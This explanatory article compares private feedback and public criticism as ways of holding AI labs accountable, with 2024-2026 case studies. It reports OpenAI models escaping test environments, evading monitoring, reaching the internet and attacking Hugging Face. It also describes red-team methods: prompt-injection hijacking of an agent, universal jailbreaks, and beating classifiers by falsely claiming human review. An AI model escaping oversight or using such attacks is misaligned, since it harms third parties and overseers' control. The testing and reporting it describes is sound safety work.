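# Private feedback and public criticism as ways of holding AI labs accountable

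## What counts as a private channel and what counts as public criticism?

Private feedback and public criticism are two ways of trying to change how an AI lab behaves. AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Someone who thinks a lab takes too little care with its models can tell the lab in confidence, tell the public, or do one and then the other. Labs do most of their testing and decision-making out of public view, so the effect of raising a concern depends largely on who raises it, who hears it, and what the hearer can do about it.

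The subject drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes by their own models. That summer and autumn, staff at several labs signed a joint letter, a researcher resigned publicly, and reporters obtained internal emails.

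### What it means to hold a lab accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability more narrowly than its frequent use to mean openness or good conduct in general. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that a sanction must at least be possible, because otherwise an organisation is only providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, since a lab could publish two hundred pages about a model's risks without being accountable to anyone.

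The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before two courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens also counts the collapse of her public image and career as a consequence. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement but usually cannot compel a remedy, and relies on parliament to press the minister. Journalists and independent researchers are in much the same position with AI labs. They cannot fine OpenAI, but they can inform regulators who can, or customers who can take their money elsewhere.

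Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation. Accountability concerns past conduct, while consultation gathers opinions before a decision, and the decision-maker has no duty to justify the outcome. By that test, much private feedback to labs is consultation. A researcher who comments on a lab's draft policy at the lab's invitation may well improve it, but the lab doesn't have to explain itself if it ignores her comments. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people who expect a hostile judgement later often change their plans beforehand.

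Bovens had the public bodies of the European Union in mind when he defined accountability. Private companies usually have fewer legal duties to explain themselves to the public, though *An Interactionist View of Accountability* says actors may also have moral and practical obligations to account for themselves. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of large language models, applies Bovens's definition to AI and lists the standards of judgement as a separate element. Judging AI labs by such standards is awkward because the labs wrote many of them.

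A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For instance, a lab might commit to testing whether each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to adding particular protections once a model can. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and each lab can revise its own. A system card, also called a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. Critics can compare the lab's own account in the card with the commitments in its framework, but neither document creates a body the lab must answer to or imposes consequences on it.

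Consequences for a lab have to come from people with some power over it. Staff can refuse work, organise or leave. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed a petition asking the US government, which has more power over the labs than they do, for a mechanism to slow AI development deliberately. *'AI could kill us all'* (The National, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300.

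Customers can stop buying. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) links this idea to the case for "permissionless innovation", whose advocates want developers to be free to release products without asking first and expect dissatisfied customers to punish the bad ones. This works best when the customer is also the person harmed, unlike the victim of a cyberattack by someone else's model. Investors can sell, "raise hell" at the annual meeting, or hold on and hope, according to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. Far more people will soon have that choice, since Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and OpenAI is preparing its own.

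Regulators can demand documents and impose fines where a statute gives them the power. Courts can order a lab to pay or to stop, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because judges work from detailed legal standards. Voters act slowly, through the people they elect. The National reported that AI had become a central issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections, but because of electricity bills and jobs rather than the risk of models escaping. Each forum applies its own criteria, so a lab that satisfies one may fail another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

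### From a quiet word to a headline

A private channel is any way of raising a concern that only the lab, or people bound to keep it confidential, will see. Public criticism is a statement about a lab's conduct that anyone can read and check. Several channels fall between the two. The table lists them all from the most closed to the most open.

| Channel | Who sees the concern | Who can act on it |
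|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a lab employee | One person, or a few | That employee, within their authority |
| Internal memo or hotline report | Managers or compliance staff | Management |
| Letter to the board | Directors | The board, which can overrule or dismiss executives |
| Evaluator's confidential report | The lab, sometimes a government body | Management, sometimes officials |
| Complaint to a regulator | Officials at first, perhaps the lab and the public later | The regulator |
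| Leaked memo | Whoever reads the story | Anyone the story reaches |
| Court filing | Anyone, unless a judge seals it | The court |
| Testimony to a legislature | Usually anyone | Legislators |
| Post, essay, press interview or open letter | Anyone | Staff, customers, investors and voters |

Private channels differ mainly in how much power the listener has to act. A colleague may agree with a criticism but be unable to change a test schedule, while a board can change it but seldom meets and learns most of what it knows from executives. Public channels differ in how strongly they discourage careless claims. A witness before a legislature has to take questions and commits a crime by lying under oath, while someone posting on X faces neither constraint.

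A complaint to a regulator falls between private and public because officials may keep it confidential for months and then publish its substance in an enforcement action. In some places whistleblower law also protects the sender. A leaked memo falls in between because it is written for a private audience and later reaches the public. In the OpenAI case, two employees emailed executives months before the escapes, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Reporters later saw the emails, and workers spoke to the newspaper without authorisation. Readers the two employees had not chosen to address then got a detailed account of the private exchange, but not the employees' names.

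Public criticism can also be hard for the public to check. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press report. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately," as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Hardly anyone outside the labs could check that claim.

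Two people still working at Anthropic then gave Coxon's account some support under their own names. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Testimony from colleagues is much weaker evidence than documents, but it gives readers more to go on than Coxon's word alone.

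### Insiders, evaluators and outsiders

How much a critic knows, and how much she may say, depends largely on her relationship to the lab. Insiders, the lab's own staff, see test results, deadlines and emails, and they often know who decided what. Bovens points out that outsiders struggle to work this out because a decision in a large organisation passes through so many people, which he calls the problem of many hands. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions on security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A critic who had only public statements to go by would probably have written to Altman.

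Insiders also have the most to lose by talking. Their contracts usually oblige them to protect confidential information, and their employer can dismiss them. Some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company, often after they leave. Such a clause can be broader than a duty of confidence because it may cover opinions and facts that are already public. OpenAI's exit agreements contained such terms until 2024. Former staff who are free to speak have knowledge that goes out of date. Coxon judged both his employers, but he had left OpenAI earlier that year, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

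Evaluators get access to a lab's models by agreement. Some work for non-profit testing organisations such as METR, others for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They may know an unreleased model better than most of the lab's employees but know nothing about the argument over whether to release it. The agreement typically specifies what they may publish and whether the lab reads it first. Even when they are free to publish criticism, they have a reason to be tactful because they will want access to the next model.

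Outsiders usually have only public information: system cards, press reports, court records, and whatever they can learn by using the products. This group includes academics, campaigners and most journalists. They can say nearly anything that defamation law permits, but they are the most likely to be wrong about what happened inside a lab. Outsiders do sometimes get inside information. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications.

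### Exit and voice

An insider can also leave. The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's products, an organisation's services or a government's policies get worse, a person can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty inclines some people to stay. *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts his objection to economists who assumed that a customer who did not switch suppliers must be "dumbly faithful". He pointed out that buyers worried about dangerous cars could also band together and press the manufacturer for safer ones.

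First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes a passage that describes voice as ranging "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Exit is less informative, because management learns that someone has left but not necessarily why. Management may even be pleased. An essay in Washington Monthly recalls Hirschman's suggestion that people who run a "lazy monopoly" have an interest in offering a way out to those whose complaints make them uncomfortable. The essay's example is failing public schools, which lost the parents who would have pushed for reform to private schools.

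Suppose a researcher at a lab believes that its safety tests are careless. She can argue with her managers, which is voice through a private channel. She keeps her salary and can still see what goes on, but if the managers say no, nobody else hears of it. She can resign quietly, in which case the lab loses her skills and her objections, and outsiders only see someone change jobs. Or she can resign and speak publicly, which combines exit with public voice, as Coxon did. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had done something similar when he left Anthropic in February 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X, although his warning that the "world is in peril" was much more cryptic. Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly and kept their jobs, though Marks noted that he was writing in a personal capacity.

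Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He later called this good reasoning for normal times, but wrote that the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 had reminded him that other situations exist. His original pattern does not fit lab researchers very well either. Leaving may mean giving up shares shortly before a stock-market listing, and speaking up may rule out jobs with other employers in a small industry. Hirschman's readers have also argued over whether voice has much influence when everyone knows that the speaker will not leave.

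People who agree that a lab is behaving dangerously still disagree about which of these routes to take. Some think that staff and evaluators who stay discreet win changes they could never get by criticizing the lab publicly, while others suspect that labs listen mainly when the public is already watching. Public criticism might get a lab to change, or it might harden the lab's position and lose the critic her access. It is unclear how legislators interpret the public silence of experts who have raised their worries only in private. People also disagree about whether a critic owes the lab a warning and a chance to reply, whether a private report should come with a publication date, how long to wait before taking a concern further, and whether to take it to a newspaper, a journal or a hearing.

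## How does private feedback change what a lab does?

People who favour raising concerns privately usually picture a critic who learns something the public can't see and tells someone at the lab with the authority to act on it. They assume the lab has not yet settled its plans, so it can change them without admitting to anyone outside that it was wrong. Any part of this can fail, and the lab may do nothing even when every part goes well.

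### How a concern becomes a decision

Private knowledge makes criticism specific. Someone who has only read a system card can say that a lab's safeguards look weak, while a tester who has seen how they work can say which message gets past them. The tester needs early access, through either a job at the lab or an access agreement. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that until recently outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A lab may use a model internally long before then. Much of the danger also depends on procedures that testing the model alone won't reveal, such as whether the lab monitors every use of it.

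The critic then has to reach whoever can act, and information gets lost on the way up even among a lab's own staff. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives an example. Around 26 May 2026 an internal team noticed a model using a software server as a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff investigating a security alert traced similar activity to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. The models' activity crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later models got onto the public internet and went on to attack Hugging Face. Each group seems to have treated what it saw as a local problem.

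Criticism is also easier to accept early. Once a lab has announced a launch date or promised a model to customers, a change of plan means a delay that other people will notice. Confidentiality makes it easier still, because managers can accept a private criticism without conceding the point in front of reporters and competitors.

Defenders of private persuasion add that outsiders often misunderstand a lab's plans and incentives, so their public arguments tend to produce proposals the lab can't use. Staff who read that former friends are campaigning against them may stop listening. A lab used to bad press may have a routine for telling employees to disregard it. People who have heard a bad version of an argument may also resist a better one later. On this view, a few one-to-one conversations that end with a named person in charge of the problem achieve more than a long public thread.

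Private conversations with a lab are hard to follow up. They rarely leave a record that people in different organisations can consult, so if a manager promises a fix and then changes jobs, the next critic may never learn of the promise. There is usually no deadline either, unlike in coordinated disclosure, the computer-security practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fixed period. And since nobody at the lab has a duty to answer, a manager can thank the critic, say that colleagues are looking into it, and do nothing more.

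### Flaws that government testers reported in 2025

The best-documented successes come from two government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with the labs, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following someone else's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had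 logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The British work was longer and broader. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Each time the institute got past a prototype's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute tried again.

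This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI also fixed settings that had let people submit or extract malicious content without triggering moderation. Towards the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests), but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

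Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day, 12 September 2025. It said that both bodies had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters meant to catch jailbreaks. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so thoroughly that the company redesigned its safeguard architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that technique. Anthropic gave no dates for individual fixes, and said it was still using the results of a recent automated attack to make improvements.

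Both accounts come from companies with a reason to present the collaboration as a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the labs gave the British institute's staff deep access, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also refers to the posts, though it credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". The collaboration is well documented, but the evidence for the fix within one business day is OpenAI's own account.

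Nearly everything in these cases also favoured a quick fix. The testers could prove their point with a working attack, they spoke directly to the engineers who could make the changes, and the labs had no reason to keep the flaws. These cases give little reason to expect the same speed from a lab that is told privately that it should postpone a profitable model, or that its whole approach to training is unsafe.

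### Reviews that changed a lab's report

Reviews of risk reports are a harder test of private feedback, because the critic disputes the lab's own judgement. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that the danger from its models is low, and it has asked METR to check some of the arguments. The first report METR reviewed was about sabotage, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) said in its published review that October that both the report and the review "underwent several revisions as a result of this process", which is unusually direct evidence that private comments changed a lab's document.

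Later cases are more ambiguous. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, but that doesn't prove that the reviewers' comments prompted the second version. In May METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published an updated review next to the original, with an appendix on the differences, so that readers could see how its opinion had changed.

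By November the disagreement had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A better report is a modest change. It can inform regulators and other researchers more accurately, and a lab that has to defend its reasoning to an informed reader may reason more carefully next time. But a lab can improve a risk report throughout and still release the model on the planned date. In 2025, METR also doubted that its review methods would work against a developer trying to game them.

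### Outsiders with access who may publish

METR's reviews already combine the private and public routes, since its staff work with confidential material and then publish their opinion of it. In 2026 this practice spread from documents to incidents and internal systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved. OpenAI used their work in its own analysis, and METR and Redwood published a separate report in August. In July METR had proposed a general approach to such investigations, which covered the questions they should answer, the access they might need, and how investigators should share their findings.

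The same two organisations then looked for weaknesses before anything went wrong. According to METR's October 2026 summary, one employee from each spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its models inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. This resembles the government testing of 2025, except that this time the testers told the public about the exercise. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although the labs give it access to models and free credits for running them.

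#### What the labs promised and what they did

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations that followed were largely about what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. The details a company most wants to hide, such as how it trains a model, may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

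On 15 October Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

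OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and will probably test its monitoring again. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

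The main differences in the terms appear below, as Reuters and Mowshowitz reported them.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluators, though Anthropic can redact and they can publicly dispute the redactions |
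| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what an employee on a risk team sees | As in the second tier |
| OpenAI pilot (Apollo) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, plus conversations with staff | Apollo, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and withhold confirmation of what staff said |

Apollo's terms unusually bar it from publishing what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no trace in the files, the public may never hear of it.

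The labs also choose who evaluates them. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already ran a joint business group with the firm. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

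#### What control over publication means in practice

An evaluator's right to publish can extend to findings that are awkward for the lab. In a large study between 12 August and 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

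METR was free to publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Their agreement let them disclose the redactions, and they added a table of what they could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is, but have to trust METR's reading of it. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

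Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. He also said that the study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it.

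McCandlish's argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the material he wants to protect. The evaluator decides its own conclusion, but the lab controls most of the evidence behind it. This is still much better than a confidential report, because a lab that hides an inconvenient fact can't be sure of hiding the conclusion drawn from it. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it does, critics can compare the two accounts.

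### Why private successes are hard to count

Nobody knows how often private feedback works. When a lab drops a bad idea after a conversation with a colleague or an evaluator, the critic may stay silent because of a confidentiality agreement or to keep a good relationship with the lab. The lab has little reason to announce that it nearly made a mistake.

The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often labs act on private feedback. Suppose that people privately raise 100 concerns with a lab in a year. If the lab acts on 80 of them and talks publicly about one in twenty of those successes, outsiders see four. They also see four if the lab acts on only 10 and talks about four of them. The same record is consistent with private feedback achieving a great deal out of sight and with it achieving almost nothing.

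The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Labs publicise successes that reflect well on them, which may be why fixed security flaws feature so heavily. Failures tend to appear when a frustrated employee talks to a reporter. Lists of changes also don't help much without totals. OpenAI listed three kinds of change that followed the British institute's reports, but didn't say how many reports led to each or whether any led to nothing.

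Better records of private feedback would reduce the uncertainty a little. In October 2025 METR published the recommendations it had made on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Such a list shows readers what the evaluator asked for as well as what the lab chose to publicize, but few private critics have the permission or patience to produce one.

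### When staff push the wrong way

Anyone counting the successes of private feedback would also have to decide which changes were improvements. Some AI safety researchers argue that others in their field often hold strong but fairly arbitrary views about what a lab must never do, and that it has sometimes been good that Anthropic's leaders came under little pressure from their staff. Their main example is Anthropic's decision to build models at the frontier of AI capabilities. They think the decision was probably right, in which case an internal revolt against it would have made the world worse. At least one defender of the decision still thinks that Anthropic's leaders were either dishonest or careless in predicting whether they would push the frontier.

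Critics reply that this view asks employees to trust their leaders merely because the leaders have more information. They argue that staff also know a good deal and supply the labour, and therefore have a duty to find out what their work contributes to and to object when, for example, the company lobbies against regulation. The two sides disagree partly about Anthropic's strategy and partly about whether executives under commercial pressure are more likely to be mistaken than researchers with firm opinions and a narrower view of the business.

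Pressure from staff does not always favour caution either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He returned within days. Employees who own shares may also want a model released sooner. Private feedback gives influence to people with access to decision-makers, and an executive who listens carefully to colleagues may hear more arguments for releasing a model quickly than for delaying it.

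## When did private warnings change nothing until they became public?

In some of the best-known stories about AI labs, somebody warns a lab privately, the lab does nothing, the press finds out, and the lab gives way. These stories are weaker evidence that publicity can succeed where private feedback has failed if the lab never received the warning, was already working on a fix, or changed because of an accident that would have forced it to act without the press coverage.

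A convincing case has to pass five tests:

1. Someone raised the problem with a person at the lab who could act on it, and documents or several witnesses confirm this.
2. The lab had time to act before the problem became public.
3. The lab did not make the change in that time.
4. The problem became public.
5. The lab then made the change, and publicity explains it better than anything else.

The hardest question is usually whether the criticism caused the change. An article is easier to credit with a change that comes within days than with one that comes six months later. It also helps if the change closely matches the criticism. If a newspaper prints four examples of a fault and the company fixes only those four, the newspaper very likely prompted the fix. Dates can mislead, though, because reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so a lab that announces a new policy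 the day before a critical story appears may be responding to the story.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own tests

Two OpenAI employees sent emails about poor monitoring months before any model escaped. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The emails became public on 29 September 2026 in a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted. The workers said that the company added no security measures. They also said that colleagues had asked for months about monitoring and about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that managers had dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

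The reporters saw the messages, so OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew of the concern. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker because it comes from the workers themselves. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Times that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster". He did not dispute the emails in his reply as printed. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its account with some care. But the account is consistent with an earlier Reuters finding, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, that the company often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and employees struggled to keep up with the data.

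The accident became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

OpenAI made its main changes in August. On the 7th it tightened controls on its most powerful models, and on the 18th it announced that it had slowed some training while it improved its safeguards. Much of this was what the two employees had wanted. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* describes a wider monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the alert is serious, staff must pause the work unless they can show it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about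 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, which may help explain why executives in a hurry had not wanted more of it.

These changes came six weeks before anyone outside OpenAI read about the emails, so publicity about the warnings can't have caused them. The obvious explanation is the Hugging Face breach. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another one. OpenAI had a second reason, which was preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. That level calls for stronger protection. By the end of August, OpenAI's own technical report had conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

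The effect of the incident is harder to separate from the effect of its publicity. Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI admitted any part in the attack, so nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if it could have kept the matter quiet. When OpenAI announced the slowdown, ABC News was already describing the attack as one of a string of autonomous hacks by the leading firms' models (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A company may well spend more on security when it has been publicly embarrassed than when an incident has only frightened it. Even so, this kind of publicity differs from a critic taking a private complaint to the press.

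One later decision came closer to the article's publication. On 28 September, the day before the article appeared, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The company probably knew the article was coming, since its spokesman had commented for it. But it had also just admitted that the model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. That failure and the researchers' concerns are enough to explain the decision without the article.

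### Bug reports from outside OpenAI

The same article reported that independent security researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their findings. In July, three researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, from there, some internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

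In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history if an attacker had already compromised the user's device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. He then wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious problem.

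Both flaws got OpenAI's attention without newspaper coverage. Wardle got a fix through a second private channel after the official one failed, which suggests that knowing the right people mattered more than following the procedure. Pusateri maintained that OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

Publicity is more likely to have changed the size of the rewards. On 2 November, five weeks after the article, OpenAI announced larger payments. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI gave the example of a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for it would rise from $6,500,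 the amount Hacktron had received, to $51,577 with bonuses.

OpenAI did not say that the press had influenced it, though the resemblance is striking. It was already strengthening its security after a bad summer, and better rewards would have been a sensible part of that. There is also no evidence that anyone had complained privately about the amounts before Wardle spoke to the Times. OpenAI promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days as well, but that period began in early October, too late to include either award the newspaper had described.

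### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that contained a non-disparagement clause and forbade them to disclose that the clause existed. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. For someone who had worked there for several years, this could be worth millions of dollars.

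Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the story on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised on X. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that a team had been correcting the standard exit papers for about a month. On 22 May Piper published internal documents, including company papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity. Within a day or so OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

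Several people had objected before this, though mostly to the staff who handled their departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth, and he said so on an internet forum. In emails that Vox published, another departing employee asked for an extra week to study the documents, and an OpenAI representative insisted on a signature within seven days. A third employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it might prevent him from selling it.

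So OpenAI certainly knew that departing employees disliked the terms. It is less clear that anyone had raised the objection with Altman or the board and been refused. A critic would need evidence of that to show that private complaint had failed at the top. Altman's claim that a fix was already under way also counts against giving Vox all the credit. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told colleagues much the same and said it was his fault the problem had lasted so long.

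Quietly correcting the standard form would have helped people who left OpenAI later, but it would not necessarily have freed those who had already signed. OpenAI was still pressing people to sign that spring. It released those who had signed six days after the first article and about a day after the second. Publicity is easily the best explanation for their release, even if OpenAI would eventually have dropped the clause without it. Whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements.

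#### Anthropic's similar terms

Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that the company had asked people to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied within days that the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He accepted that this conflicted with the company's mission.

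McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. If so, the work began about a week after OpenAI's retreat but before Habryka's post. Publicity about OpenAI therefore seems to have prompted the change, and Habryka's post then got Anthropic to explain it in public. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed could say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's, which covered criticism of any kind, but Anthropic's terms had also been much milder, since a critic could lose at most her severance pay.

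### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

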